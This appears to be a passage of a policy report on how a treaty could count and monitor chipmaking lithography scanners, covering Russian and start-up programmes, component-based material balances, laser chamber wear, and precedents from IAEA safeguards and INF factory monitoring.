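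Vasily Shpak, a deputy industry minister, forecast production of 350-nanometre equipment in 2024 and 130-nanometre equipment in 2026, according to laser.nsc.ru, a Novosibirsk research site. The first date has slipped by two years and the second by at least one. ZNTC did meet a looser promise from the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, who said in September 2024 that a 130-nanometre machine would exist in 2026 (www1.ru, 2024). He named 90 to 65 nanometres as the next goal.

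Much of the engineering comes from Belarus. Planar, in Minsk, has made steppers and mask equipment since Soviet times, and by 2013 its design bureau had reduced the feature size its machines could print from 5 micrometres to 180 nm. Documents seen by CNews show that Planar developed the 130 nm stepper, made its mechanical assemblies and set up the prototype for roughly 500 million roubles. ZNTC handled the overall design, lens calculations and process development.

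Because of this division of labour, Planar's file on a stepper in Zelenograd would be in Minsk, formally outside Russia's control. A vendor record held abroad is useful only if the country holding it is willing to expose a false declaration by the country using the machine. Belarus is Russia's closest ally, so inspectors would have little reason to expect Planar to contradict a false Russian declaration.

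The established makers' records are more useful for machines of this class already in Russian fabs. Konstantin Lapotko, a project manager at the Russian company SNDGLOBAL, told CNews that Russia has 25 to 40 such imported machines and will need 15 to 25 new ones by about 2030 to 2032. Some imports may be hard to trace. heise online's *Chip production* cites Dutch press reports that Russian companies bought obsolete ASML machines from China, and ASML's records might still list the Chinese owners.

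These steppers would not give Russia AI accelerators. NVIDIA's GeForce 6800, a large 130-nanometre graphics chip from 2004, had 222 million transistors, while the A100 has about 54 billion. The A100 also covers 826 mm², more than the 484 mm² that the 350-nanometre stepper can expose at once. But a registry that sorted machines by wavelength alone would put the 130-nanometre stepper in the same class as an immersion scanner, because both use 193 nm light. CNews does not report the stepper's numerical aperture or overlay, which would help distinguish the two.

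ZNTC has also developed an electron-beam machine for 150-nanometre work, which makes masks or draws patterns directly on wafers, according to CNews' *В России создали суверенную установку электронно-лучевой литографии для выпуска чипов* (2026).

### X-ray projects in Zelenograd and Novosibirsk

Russian engineers often count EUV as "X-ray lithography". The National Research University of Electronic Technology (MIET), also in Zelenograd, has been working since at least 2022 on a maskless machine at 13.5 nm, the wavelength ASML's EUV machines use. Instead of a fixed mask, it would have a "dynamic mask", a chip covered with tiny elements that switch individually to form the pattern. MIET's *University scientists develop a domestic maskless lithograph* describes two designs, one that controls how much radiation each element lets through and one that controls how much each element reflects. The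 machine is meant to make chips at 28 nm, 16 nm and below.

MIET gives no date for a working machine and describes the dynamic masks as models that the team will build and test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia Invests in Home Grown X-Ray Lithography Tech*, the state contract is worth 670 million roubles ($8.5 million). That is about a fortieth of the price of one ASML EUV scanner. A project to build the machine would follow only if this research succeeds, according to Technopolis Moscow's *A unique installation for printing microchips will be created*. *Project of X-ray optical scheme of a lithograph* (Malyshev, Chkhalo and Yakunin, 2023) is a design on paper for the optics of a machine of this kind, with a mask of small holes and a synchrotron as the source.

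A synchrotron is a ring-shaped particle accelerator, usually large enough to need its own building, so inspectors could hardly miss a lithography machine that depended on one. MIET also proposes a plasma source, which would be much easier to hide.

The Novosibirsk project, Orel-7, would use the SKIF synchrotron and a wavelength of 0.7 nm. The headline of Antonov's *В этом году в России планируют запустить 28-нанометровый литограф* promises a 28-nanometre machine this year, but the article says that researchers are working on "digital copies" of the equipment. The project's own team called its February 2026 seminar talk a "design vision", according to the programme of the Institute of Semiconductor Physics' *I конференция-семинар «Физические проблемы технологии рентгеновской литографии»* (2026).

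### The 11.2 nm roadmap

The most detailed Russian proposal comes from the Institute for Physics of Microstructures in Nizhny Novgorod. Nikolai Chkhalo, its deputy director, worked with ASML and the German optics maker Zeiss on EUV until 2014. In *Новая концепция развития высокопроизводительной рентгеновской литографии*, Chkhalo (2024) argues that copying ASML's machine would fail. ASML combined the best components from around the world, which he thinks one country is unlikely to manage alone, and only five chipmakers can afford the machine.

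His alternative is a response to how much light ASML's design loses. Nearly everything absorbs EUV, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses, and the light reflects 12 times between the source and the wafer, counting the mask. Each reflection keeps at most about 70 per cent of the light, so at most about 1.4 per cent remains after all 12. Filters reduce that to less than 0.9 per cent. To compensate, ASML's machine fires a 21.5 kW laser at droplets of molten tin. The laser system takes up a whole floor, the installation draws about a megawatt, and tin contaminates the first mirror so badly that it needs replacing about every two weeks.

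Chkhalo would change the wavelength to 11.2 nm and replace the tin with xenon, a gas that does not coat the mirrors. Mirrors of ruthenium and beryllium would reflect less than 3 per cent more light at each reflection, but over 12 reflections this would make the optical system about 1.4 times as efficient. The shorter wavelength also allows a numerical aperture of 0.27 instead of 0.33, which makes the mirrors easier to manufacture, with almost the same theoretical resolution limit (0.25 × 11.2 / 0.27 ≈ 10.4 nm, against 10.2 nm). Resists containing silicon should absorb more of the light. Chkhalo expects the machine to need about 100 kW, with somewhat lower throughput.

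The argument is coherent, but the performance figures are forecasts by the person proposing the machine. The AI Futures Project notes that ASML tried xenon before it switched to tin. This objection is weaker at the new wavelength, because xenon radiates more strongly near 11 nm than at 13.5 nm. But Russia would have to develop its own mirrors, masks and resists for that wavelength, with little help from the industry built around 13.5 nm.

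The institute's roadmap runs from 40-nanometre technology in 2026 to below 10 nanometres in 2037. Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* describes it as more realistic than some earlier Russian plans but unproven. An earlier plan, also reported by Tom's Hardware, was for a 7-nanometre machine by 2028, so the target date for advanced chips has moved back by about nine years.

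Chkhalo has said that no one in Russia needs ASML's throughput. That may be right commercially, but a slow machine could still matter to a treaty. If one patterned 10 wafers an hour, ran half the time and handled 15 critical layers on each wafer, while imported scanners did the rest, it would support about 2,900 wafers a year. With 60 large processors on each wafer and one in five working, that is about 35,000 working chips a year.

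### Other states

It is unclear whether India, Iran or North Korea has its own lithography programme, and a lack of press reports would not rule one out. Outsiders know about the Russian work largely from state contracts, price offers and interviews at trade fairs, and a secret programme would produce few of these. Investment in chipmaking also doesn't imply investment in lithography machines. India is subsidising new fabs, but Taiwan's Powerchip is supplying the process technology for the largest of them.

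A treaty could require every party to file a declaration, even if it has nothing to declare. A state that reported no programme and was later found to have one would then be in clear breach. Without this requirement, a state with an undeclared programme could claim a misunderstanding.

### Substrate and Lace

Substrate came to public attention in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) describes the company's machine, which uses a particle accelerator to generate X-rays for lithography, and rates its chances of success as low. According to the trade outlet Bits&Chips, Substrate claims to have printed an array of contacts 12 nm across, and connections between layers with centres 30 nm apart. The 30 nm spacing is about the same as the finest wire pitch in the "five-nanometre" processes used to make most AI chips. The company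 also says it can cut the cost of an advanced wafer from about $100,000 to below $10,000 by 2030.

Substrate's claims have little outside confirmation. The Particle.news digest *Substrate Touts X-Ray Lithography Breakthrough After $100 Million Raise* says Reuters could not independently verify the images Substrate released. TechInsights' *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* quotes unnamed industry experts, one of whom said "They definitely have something", and notes that IBM demonstrated a very similar method in the early 1990s. That precedent makes the printed patterns more believable, but it also weakens the case for the commercial plan because chipmakers did not adopt X-ray lithography then. The tool's overlay and throughput are unknown.

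Substrate plans to build complete fabs around its own machine, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*. If it does, it may never sell a machine. A foreign inspector would then face the same problem as with a Chinese scanner in a Chinese fab, and would also have no sales contract or customer acceptance test to request.

Lace Lithography, founded in Bergen in 2022, wants to pattern chips with a beam of helium atoms. The Reuters reporters Cherney and Nellis give the beam's width as 0.1 nm and compare it with the 13.5 nm of ASML's light. The comparison is too favorable to Lace, because 13.5 nm is a wavelength rather than a beam width, and a narrow beam does not indicate how fast the tool can pattern chips.

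Lace raised €40 million in March 2026 to move from experimental set-ups to industrial systems. It expects to sell machines in the next decade, according to *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho* (van Gerven, 2026). It has built prototypes and aims to put a test machine in a pilot fab around 2029 (The Next Web, 2026). CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes the technology as a proof of concept and lists validation with the Belgian research centre imec as part of the project. Imec's measurements would be the first strong outside evidence that the machine works, since investment from Microsoft's venture fund shows only interest in the idea.

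According to the AI Futures Project, a third start-up, xLight, is developing an accelerator that would supply EUV light to ASML's scanners. ASML would have its usual records for those scanners, but a brighter light source from another company could raise their throughput above the recorded figure.

### Which programmes could matter within ten years

The ZNTC steppers need only a yearly declaration of their number, locations, wavelength and numerical aperture. China's progress is a rough guide to how fast Russia might advance. SMEE had a dry 193 nm prototype in 2011, and the first credible report of a Chinese immersion scanner in a fab came 14 years later. At that pace, Russia's 2026 prototype would lead to an immersion scanner around 2040. Russia could take longer because it is spending far less than China, with about $70 million for the whole 130 nm programme, but its engineers can now learn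 from more examples.

MIET's machine and Orel-7 also need only a yearly declaration of their sites, funding and progress until one of them prints a pattern on a wafer. After that, yearly declarations would be too infrequent.

Substrate, Lace and Russia's 11.2 nm programme could matter by 2036. Substrate is the most likely to, because it says it is already printing features of the relevant size, while the Russian programme has produced the fewest results so far. If Substrate moves at the pace ASML did with EUV, it would begin commercial production in the late 2030s, but a government willing to bear the cost could have some chips sooner. A registry should therefore list each prototype from these three programmes, and inspectors should be allowed to see it run. The United States would have to give foreign inspectors the same access to Substrate that it would want to China's scanner makers.

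## Can scanners be counted through their light sources, optics and stages?

If inspectors cannot trust a toolmaker's count of finished scanners, they could count parts instead. Every scanner needs a light source, a projection lens and a wafer stage. Few organisations can make any of these parts, and each part usually comes from a different one, so a government hiding a scanner would also have to falsify several organisations' records of its parts. Nobody appears to have tried this with lithography machines. The idea comes from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors compare the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it.

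Tracking every part would be impractical. According to the AI Futures Project, ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and one EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. Many of these components, such as pumps and cables, have too many other uses to be worth counting.

### The light source

An immersion scanner gets its light from an argon fluoride excimer laser. A high-voltage discharge through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon creates short-lived argon fluoride molecules, which emit 193 nm light as they break apart. The light must be bright, and its wavelengths must span only a fraction of a picometre (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre), because the glass in the projection lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts and a wider range would blur the image. Current immersion lasers use two gas chambers, one to make a weak pulse with this narrow range of wavelengths and one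 to amplify it, and fire about 6,000 pulses a second.

Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent hold more than 80 per cent of the market for these lasers, according to Tom's Hardware. Cymer is American and has belonged to ASML since 2013, while Gigaphoton is Japanese. The main Chinese maker is Beijing RSLaser, which shipped the country's first high-power excimer laser in 2018. It has a 193-nanometre prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second and is meant for 90- and 65-nanometre machines. Tom's Hardware considers the prototype generations behind what a 28-nanometre immersion scanner needs. If so, either the new Shanghai scanners use someone else's laser or RSLaser has made progress that it has not published.

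Chinese researchers are also working on a 193 nm laser that needs no gas. AIRCAS's *Breakthrough in Deep Ultraviolet Laser Technology* (2025) describes a compact solid-state laser from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Taiwanese news site Anue (2025) gives its average power as 70 milliwatts. A 60-watt immersion laser fires for roughly five seconds per wafer, delivering 300 joules. At 70 milliwatts, that would take more than an hour. The device is far too weak for a factory, but inspectors who counted only excimer lasers would miss a more powerful successor.

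EUV sources are at an earlier stage. Langdao Silex lists more than 100 hours of continuous running for the 15-watt source it exhibited in October 2026, according to IT之家's *朗道燧岩 EUV 光源系统样机 2026 工博会首秀* (2026). Its higher-power series has only completed a proof of principle. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* adds that the company never switched the exhibit on and probably measured the 15 watts at the glowing plasma. ASML measures power where the light enters the scanner's optics, and its commercial production sources reached about 250 watts there in 2018 and 2019.

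Langdao claims that 90 per cent of its light source is domestic, but does not say whether that is by number of parts or by value. Its staff told 聯合新聞網 that the rest is mainly key components whose import is blocked, and that Chinese substitutes are less stable. They put volume production three to five years away.

### The projection lens

The projection lens forms a quarter-size image of the mask on the wafer. It is a column of roughly 15 to 20 glass elements, sometimes more, many of them 200 to 300 mm across, and shape errors of a few nanometres can spoil the image. The lens also sets the numerical aperture. A fab can replace a laser with a stronger one, but it cannot turn a dry scanner's lens into an immersion lens. EUV machines use a set of mirrors instead of a lens.

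Carl Zeiss has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983, and Nikon and Canon make their own. ASML owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics, and ASML's contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, as the AI Futures Project explains.

China's work on scanner optics centres on the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and on linked companies, including Changchun Guoke Precision Optics and Beijing Guowang Optics. Guoke reportedly developed a 193 nm lens with a numerical aperture of 0.75, which suits a 90-nanometre dry scanner but is well short of the 1.35 of ASML's immersion machines. Another company, Maolai Optics, makes lens components for i-line scanners. The machine that SMIC has been testing must have an immersion lens, but no public account identifies the lens's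 maker or gives its aperture.

### The wafer stage

The stage carries the wafer under the lens while the mask moves four times as fast in the same or opposite direction. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that the stage in an EUV machine positions the wafer to within a nanometre and corrects itself 20,000 times a second. A wafer moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 0.8 nm in a billionth of a second, so even a very small timing error between mask and wafer shifts the pattern. A poor stage ruins overlay however good the lens is. Most modern scanners have two stages so they can measure one wafer while exposing another.

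ASML designs its own stages, with the Dutch company VDL as a key supplier. The best-known Chinese maker is Beijing U-Precision Tech, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University and has developed twin stages for SMEE's dry scanners. Its progress on immersion stages is hard to judge from outside. Immersion stages are harder to build because they have to move quickly without spilling the water under the lens or trapping bubbles in it.

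A country can have all three parts without having a scanner. *China's Chip Bosses Urge Policy to Create 'China's ASML'* reports that Chinese chip executives and academics wrote in 2026 that separate institutions had made breakthroughs in EUV light sources, stages and optics, but that nobody had yet combined them into a complete system. A count of components will therefore include some that exist for years without belonging to any machine.

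### Parts that still come from Japan

Most components of the new immersion scanners are Chinese, but some critical parts still come from Japan, according to The Information's sources, as reported by Tom's Hardware. The sources did not identify the parts. Lasers and precision optics are plausible candidates, since China's substitutes for these seem weakest and Japan has established makers of both, but this is a guess.

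An imported part would help inspectors a great deal. If each scanner contained one Japanese laser, the seller in Japan would have a record of that laser, even though the scanner itself has no vendor record. This advantage disappears as China replaces the imported part with its own.

Counting scanners from component sales also depends on the seller knowing who the buyer is. The AI Futures Project describes networks of intermediary companies that buy ASML suppliers' parts second-hand for China's EUV project and conceal the real customer. Export licences can't replace sales files, because they exist only where a government requires them. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told the US Congress that specialised components for chipmaking tools, including some parts of EUV machines, often face no export controls.

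The same report by The Information blamed delays at local suppliers for limiting scanner output in 2026. Inspectors would want to know which suppliers were delayed, because the scarcest part sets the tightest limit on how many scanners can be built.

They would also need a complete list of suppliers, and share prices are a poor basis for one. Liu (2026) writes in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that shares in Yongxin Optics, Highly Group and Wavelength Opto-Electronic rose by their daily limit after the July report. Those rises show which companies investors associate with lithography, not who sold lenses to whom. Opening a scanner and tracing its parts would produce a better list.

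### The material balance

For each type of component, the balance since production began is:

made + imported = installed + spares + exported + scrapped

Inspectors don't know how many components are installed in scanners, so they take the total supply and subtract the components they can confirm are elsewhere. The rest could be in scanners. Dividing that remainder by the number of components each scanner needs gives the maximum number of scanners.

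Suppose a state declares 20 immersion scanners. All the figures below are invented.

| | Projection lenses | Lasers | Wafer stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 31 | 38 | 60 |
| Imported | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Confirmed spares | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Confirmed exports | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Confirmed scrap | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Confirmed other uses | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Possibly installed | 23 | 31 | 52 |
| Needed per scanner | 1 | 1 | 2 |
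| Ceiling on scanners | 23 | 31 | 26 |

The lenses give the lowest ceiling. If the lens figures are right, the state has at most 23 scanners, so the 11 surplus lasers are no reason to suspect 11 hidden machines. The declaration of 20 could still be true, because the three extra lenses could be in a laboratory or forgotten in storage.

A dishonest state could also hide three scanners without falsifying anything, because they fit under the ceiling. The balance can't rule out hidden scanners up to the number of unexplained parts, so inspectors have to keep looking for the three lenses until they find them or narrow down where they went.

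Hiding more than three scanners takes more work. If the state really had 28, the lens maker's records would have to omit at least five lenses and the stage maker's at least four stages, though the laser records would not need to change. Falsifying two sets of records is harder than falsifying one because each maker has its own glass or motor suppliers, test logs and payroll, but it is still possible because every maker answers to the same government. A ceiling calculated entirely from domestic records therefore shows only whether those records are consistent. It reliably caps the number of scanners only where inspectors have physical or foreign evidence for the supply figures.

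The table counts a lens as "confirmed" scrapped only if inspectors have seen its remains. If they have seen the remains of only three of the seven scrapped lenses, the other four go back into the balance and the lens ceiling rises to 27. The lowest ceiling is then the one for stages, at 26.

### Where the count goes wrong

Spares are the simplest problem. A fab that runs day and night keeps spare parts, and a toolmaker with unreliable suppliers may stockpile them. Inspectors can count the spares, but a fab can install a spare laser in a scanner the week after the inspectors leave. Inspectors would have to seal large spares or visit often.

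Inspectors can't reliably count scanners from glass purchases, because lens makers reject many of the lenses they start. If a maker bought enough glass for 100 lenses and says that 31 passed, inspectors couldn't tell from the purchase records whether 40 had passed, enough for nine more scanners. Counting finished lenses works better. Before delivery, the maker measures how much each lens distorts light, and the resulting map differs from lens to lens. A full set of these maps would be hard to fake if inspectors checked it against the lenses in a sample of scanners.

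Lasers are hard to use for counting scanners because other industries buy them too. Jiang (2022), who works at RSLaser, lists manufacturing, medicine and research as further uses of excimer lasers in *Key Technologies and Applications of Excimer Laser as Light Sources in Lithography*. Eye surgeons reshape corneas with the same 193 nm wavelength used in lithography. Surgical lasers fire far fewer pulses and do not need such pure light, so inspectors could count only lasers that meet a lithography specification. Even then, a delivery would not prove that there is a new scanner, because some lithography lasers go to fabs as replacements or to laboratories for testing resists. Kim, in *Cymer qualifies new argon fluoride (ArF) light source*, reported that when Cymer launched a new immersion light source in 2020, it planned to ship it to "leading chipmakers".

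The ratio of parts to scanners may also change. An ordinary light source serves one scanner, but the accelerator that the start-up xLight is developing could in theory serve between ten and 20 at once, according to 陳, in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*. Inspectors in a fab with such an accelerator would count its beam outlets or rely on the optics.

### Machines built from salvaged parts

China's EUV prototype reportedly contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and components from ASML's suppliers, Nikon and Canon. Tom's Hardware mentions a separate report of a prototype that was built around an intercepted Cymer light source and has produced no chips. The AI Futures Project cites a Reuters report of a team of about 100 recent graduates who take components apart to copy them and earn bonuses for putting them back together.

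A balance that covers only new parts misses scanners built with reused ones. Suppose engineers move the lens from an imported scanner into a Chinese frame. The Chinese lens makers' records do not change, and ASML's file may still list the old scanner at its original address. If the old frame stays empty, only one scanner works, although the registry may list two. Both work if the old frame receives a newly made Chinese lens.

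The equation therefore needs another term on the supply side, for parts recovered from dismantled machines. To estimate it, inspectors would have to check that every scanner in the vendor records still exists and has its major parts. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. If owners had dismantled one in 20, they would have recovered nine lenses, though not all of them would be immersion lenses. Nine is more than the reported output of immersion scanners for 2026, which is about five according to Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026).

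A dismantled scanner does not prove cheating, because its owner may have needed the parts to keep another machine running. Peter Wennink, a former ASML chief executive, has said that the company can service most of its machines in China but cannot supply export-controlled spare parts of American origin. That restriction gives owners a reason to strip machines for parts, and a ban on servicing would give them a stronger one.

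A salvaged Zeiss lens or Cymer laser normally has a serial number, and its maker can say which machine it first went into. Treating the projection lens as the scanner's legal identity would simplify record-keeping, because each scanner has one lens, owners rarely replace it, and it largely determines what the machine can print. A frame would then count as a scanner only while it had a lens, and otherwise as spare parts.

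### Worn-out laser chambers as a second check

Lenses and stages can last for many years, but a laser chamber has to be replaced after a certain number of pulses because the discharge erodes its electrodes. Laser makers have published lifetimes from around ten billion pulses for early argon fluoride models to several tens of billions for recent ones. The number of chambers a fab has replaced therefore roughly indicates how much it has used its scanners.

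The number of wafer exposures gives a rough estimate of how often a scanner needs a new chamber. Exposing one patch of a wafer takes about 50 milliseconds, or 300 pulses at 6,000 pulses a second. A wafer has about 100 patches, so exposing the whole wafer once takes about 30,000 pulses. The busy scanner in the earlier example, with 1.75 million wafer exposures a year, would fire about 52 billion pulses a year. If a chamber lasts 30 billion pulses, the owner would replace it a little under twice a year.

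Suppose a fab declares 12 scanners but replaces 36 amplifier chambers in a year. If each chamber lasted 30 billion pulses, together they could have supplied 36 million exposures, enough to keep about 21 scanners fully busy. Inspectors would have good reason to ask about the difference. The fab might answer that its Chinese-made chambers last only 17.5 billion pulses, in which case 12 scanners would account for all 36. This is believable for a new supplier, and inspectors could test it by examining old chambers and the pulse counts stored in each laser's control system.

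Inspectors could also divide pulse counts by 30,000 to get the number of wafer exposures, which would let them estimate chip production without relying on the state's own throughput figure. The divisor varies with the resist and the laser's energy, so inspectors would have to measure it on each type of scanner.

Like the material balance, this check will miss a hidden scanner that has its own secret supply, in this case of chambers. It detects only hidden scanners that draw their chambers from the declared supply, because those will show up as excess consumption. Makers also refurbish used chambers, so a count of deliveries can include the same chamber twice.

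### How inspectors checked South Africa's uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a comparable problem in South Africa, which joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. South Africa had enriched uranium for years without full international inspection, so the agency had no earlier baseline. The IAEA's member states asked it to verify that the declaration was complete as well as accurate.

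Inspectors worked backwards from the operating records, including years of daily logs from the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. The total amount of the isotope stays the same:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails

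If the state had hidden some of the product, the right-hand side would be smaller than the left. The inspectors also interviewed staff and accepted an offer to visit any site they wished. In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, though its uranium-235 calculations still showed apparent discrepancies. Small measurement errors can shift the balance considerably, since a mistake of 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of tails changes it by 10 kg. After further work, the agency concluded in 1993 that the balance was consistent with the feed.

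In March 1993, between those two reports, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Until then, the inspectors had been checking uranium from a weapons programme the government had not admitted. They could verify how much material existed without learning what it had been for. This is mildly encouraging for a scanner registry, because inspectors need to find the machines but don't necessarily need a full history of the programme that built them.

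Operating logs should carry over well. A lens maker's test records, a laser factory's gas purchases and a fab's pulse counts are separate records of the same production, so inspectors could check them against each other. Counting is also easier in one respect, because lenses are whole objects and a missing one cannot be a rounding error.

The physics of uranium accounting carries over less well. Enrichment conserves uranium-235, so inspectors could check the paperwork by measuring the tails themselves. But a lens factory need not leave a measurable trace of each lens it ships. The nearest equivalents to tails are rejected lenses and worn-out laser chambers, which are useful only if the makers keep them.

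South Africa was also unusually cooperative. It had shut the pilot plant in 1990, had given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. China's scanner programme is growing, and its companies have commercial secrets to protect from the countries that would send the inspectors. North Korea is an example of a less willing state. In 1992 the IAEA found that samples from its nuclear sites did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea then refused access to two suspected waste sites, and the agency could not establish the true amount.

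South Africa had destroyed much of the paperwork on its weapons before the inspectors arrived, but the enrichment plant's logs survived, and the agency's calculation depended on them. A treaty on scanners could therefore require toolmakers and their suppliers to preserve production logs, rejected lenses and used chambers from the day it is signed.

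## How could factories that build scanners be declared and monitored?

Old production logs would help inspectors work out how many scanners a plant has already built, but to keep the count accurate, they would also have to monitor the plants that build new ones. Nobody appears to have monitored a lithography factory this way, but inspectors have spent years outside a Soviet missile plant and an American rocket-motor plant, and have monitored Iranian workshops that made parts for uranium centrifuges. A scheme for scanners could borrow most of its steps from these cases.

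### What a state would declare

Each state would list every building where workers assemble scanners, and every factory that makes projection lenses, lithography lasers or wafer stages. Listing buildings is safer than listing companies, because companies may share premises and staff. Each entry would give the owner, the floor plan, the exits, what the site makes and how many units it completes a year.

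Inspectors would then walk through the building with the floor plan. Baker counts this kind of layout check among the routine work at declared nuclear sites. In a scanner plant, the most useful thing to check is the number of integration bays, the cleanroom spaces where technicians put a whole machine together and test it. The bays cap the plant's output:

maximum output per year = bays × 52 / weeks each machine spends in a bay

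A hypothetical plant with six bays, where each machine occupies a bay for eight weeks, can finish at most 39 machines a year. If it declares 20, about half the bay time needs an explanation. The cause might be slow work, repairs or undeclared machines. The eight-week figure comes from the plant, so inspectors should check it by following a few machines through the bays.

The plant would have to reveal much less about the machine's design. To tell an immersion scanner from a dry one, inspectors need only the machine's wavelength, its numerical aperture, the outside dimensions of its main modules and the position of its serial plates. The plant could keep the exact shape of each lens element, the software that controls the stage and the chipmaker's process recipes behind screens, as long as inspectors could confirm that no screen hid a space big enough for another machine.

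Half-built machines complicate the first count. If a bare frame counted as a scanner, the plant would have to register frames that it later scrapped. But the plant could keep a dozen unregistered machines, each missing one part, if only finished machines counted. Treating a machine as a scanner once it has its projection lens, as with salvaged scanners, would avoid both problems, provided inspectors listed loose frames and lenses separately. Inspectors should count at every site within the same few days, with shipments between sites stopped, or they could miss a machine in transit.

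The machine would also get its registry number when its lens is fitted. Inspectors would record that number with the serial numbers of the frame, lens, laser and stages, and mark the machine so that they could recognise it later.

### Shipments and exits

Before shipping a machine, the plant would send the treaty body the machine's registry number, the number of crates, the destination and the expected arrival date. Fourteen days' notice, the period that Scher and colleagues propose for moving AI chips, would probably be enough. The receiving fab would confirm the delivery, so the treaty body would notice within weeks if a machine never arrived.

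Inspectors at the exits could ignore anything too small or too light to hold the projection lens, the most important part of a scanner. An immersion lens is over a metre tall and weighs hundreds of kilograms, so inspectors would need to check vans and lorries but not staff on foot. A camera and a scale at each exit would record every load big and heavy enough to hold a lens.

Opening crates is more intrusive, so the plant would want to limit it. Suppose the invented plant sends out 200 crates a year, 40 of them large enough for a lens, and three of those 40 contain an undeclared lens. If inspectors open eight crates at random from all 200, they have about a 12 per cent chance of finding at least one undeclared lens. If they pick eight at random from the 40 large crates, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and opening 21 raises it to 90 per cent. X-raying every large crate would do better, and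 a coarse image could show that a crate held a lens without revealing the shape of the glass.

A plant that makes 20 scanners a year ships one every two or three weeks, so a few resident inspectors could be present for every shipment. Inspectors could monitor lens, laser and stage factories with cameras at the exits and quarterly visits. Twice-yearly visits might be enough for a plant that makes only older dry scanners.

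### Votkinsk and Magna

The closest precedent for monitoring factory exits is a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, it mainly required them to destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km within three years. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage in a similar canister. Inspectors could tell them apart by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Dry and immersion scanners pose much the same problem because they can look alike from outside.

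The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live at Votkinsk and watch the plant day and night for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. They could weigh, measure and image any railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, and eight times a year they could choose a missile and look inside its open canister. Soviet inspectors had a similar post in Magna, Utah, outside a factory that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The United States was not building a lookalike missile there, and offered the site to make the arrangement reciprocal.

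This system took a long time to set up. The first inspectors arrived in July 1988, but the two governments did not agree on detailed procedures for exits, patrols and measurements until December 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists. CargoScan, the American X-ray system at Votkinsk, was not ready until January 1990. The two sides then argued over its use, and in March the Soviets sent out three missiles without an X-ray before the two sides reached a settlement. If a scanner treaty left such details until later, inspectors could miss the first 18 months of shipments, or 30 scanners at 20 a year.

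The monitoring then ran for its full 13 years. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency credits the mission with building trust between the two countries (quoted in The Moscow Times, 2012). An agency's praise for its own programme is weak evidence, but negotiators did use the method again. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the television cameras and other equipment that inspectors could install at monitored plants under the next major missile treaty.

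Baker finds no known major failure in the INF verification system, which also included satellites and inspections of bases. But the United States later concluded that Russia had broken the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) describes what Washington told Moscow about the missile, including the coordinates of test flights and the names of the companies that built it. The United States almost certainly learned these details through intelligence work, since the resident inspectors had lost their INF rights in 2001 and even before that could see only what left Votkinsk. Exit monitoring at Aishengna's plant would likewise not detect an undeclared plant elsewhere.

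### Annex I of the Additional Protocol

The IAEA applies a lighter method to far more countries. Its older safeguards concentrated on nuclear material at declared sites, and Baker notes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of them. In response, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 also covers factories that never handle uranium. Its Annex I lists 15 kinds of manufacturing, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling centrifuges and producing nuclear-grade graphite. A state must report the location and scale of each within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and update the report every year. It must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment every quarter.

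Inspectors can't visit these factories routinely, but they can ask for access, usually with 24 hours' notice, to resolve an inconsistency or a question about the declaration. The state may then cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial secrets. If it cannot provide access to a manufacturing site, it only has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency another way.

The protocol is in force in more than 140 states, and it has exposed secret work. Having to file a declaration can make a government ask its own laboratories what they have been doing. In 2004, in connection with its first declaration, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a small amount of uranium four years earlier.

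An Annex I declaration would be a good first step for scanners, and would suit programmes that have yet to print a wafer, such as MIET's. It would work poorly as a permanent system because it gives the scale of a plant's operations but doesn't identify individual machines, so inspectors would have no list to compare with the scanners they later found in fabs.

### Rotors and bellows in Iran

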